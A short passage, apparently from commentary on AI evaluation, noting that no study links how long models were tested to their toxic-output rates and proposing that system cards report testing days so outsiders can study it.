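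No published study has compared how long models were tested with how many toxic replies they produce per million outputs. OpenAI could start one using its own testing dates and deployment simulations, but outsiders have neither. If every system card included a table of testing days, outsiders would have half of the data they need.
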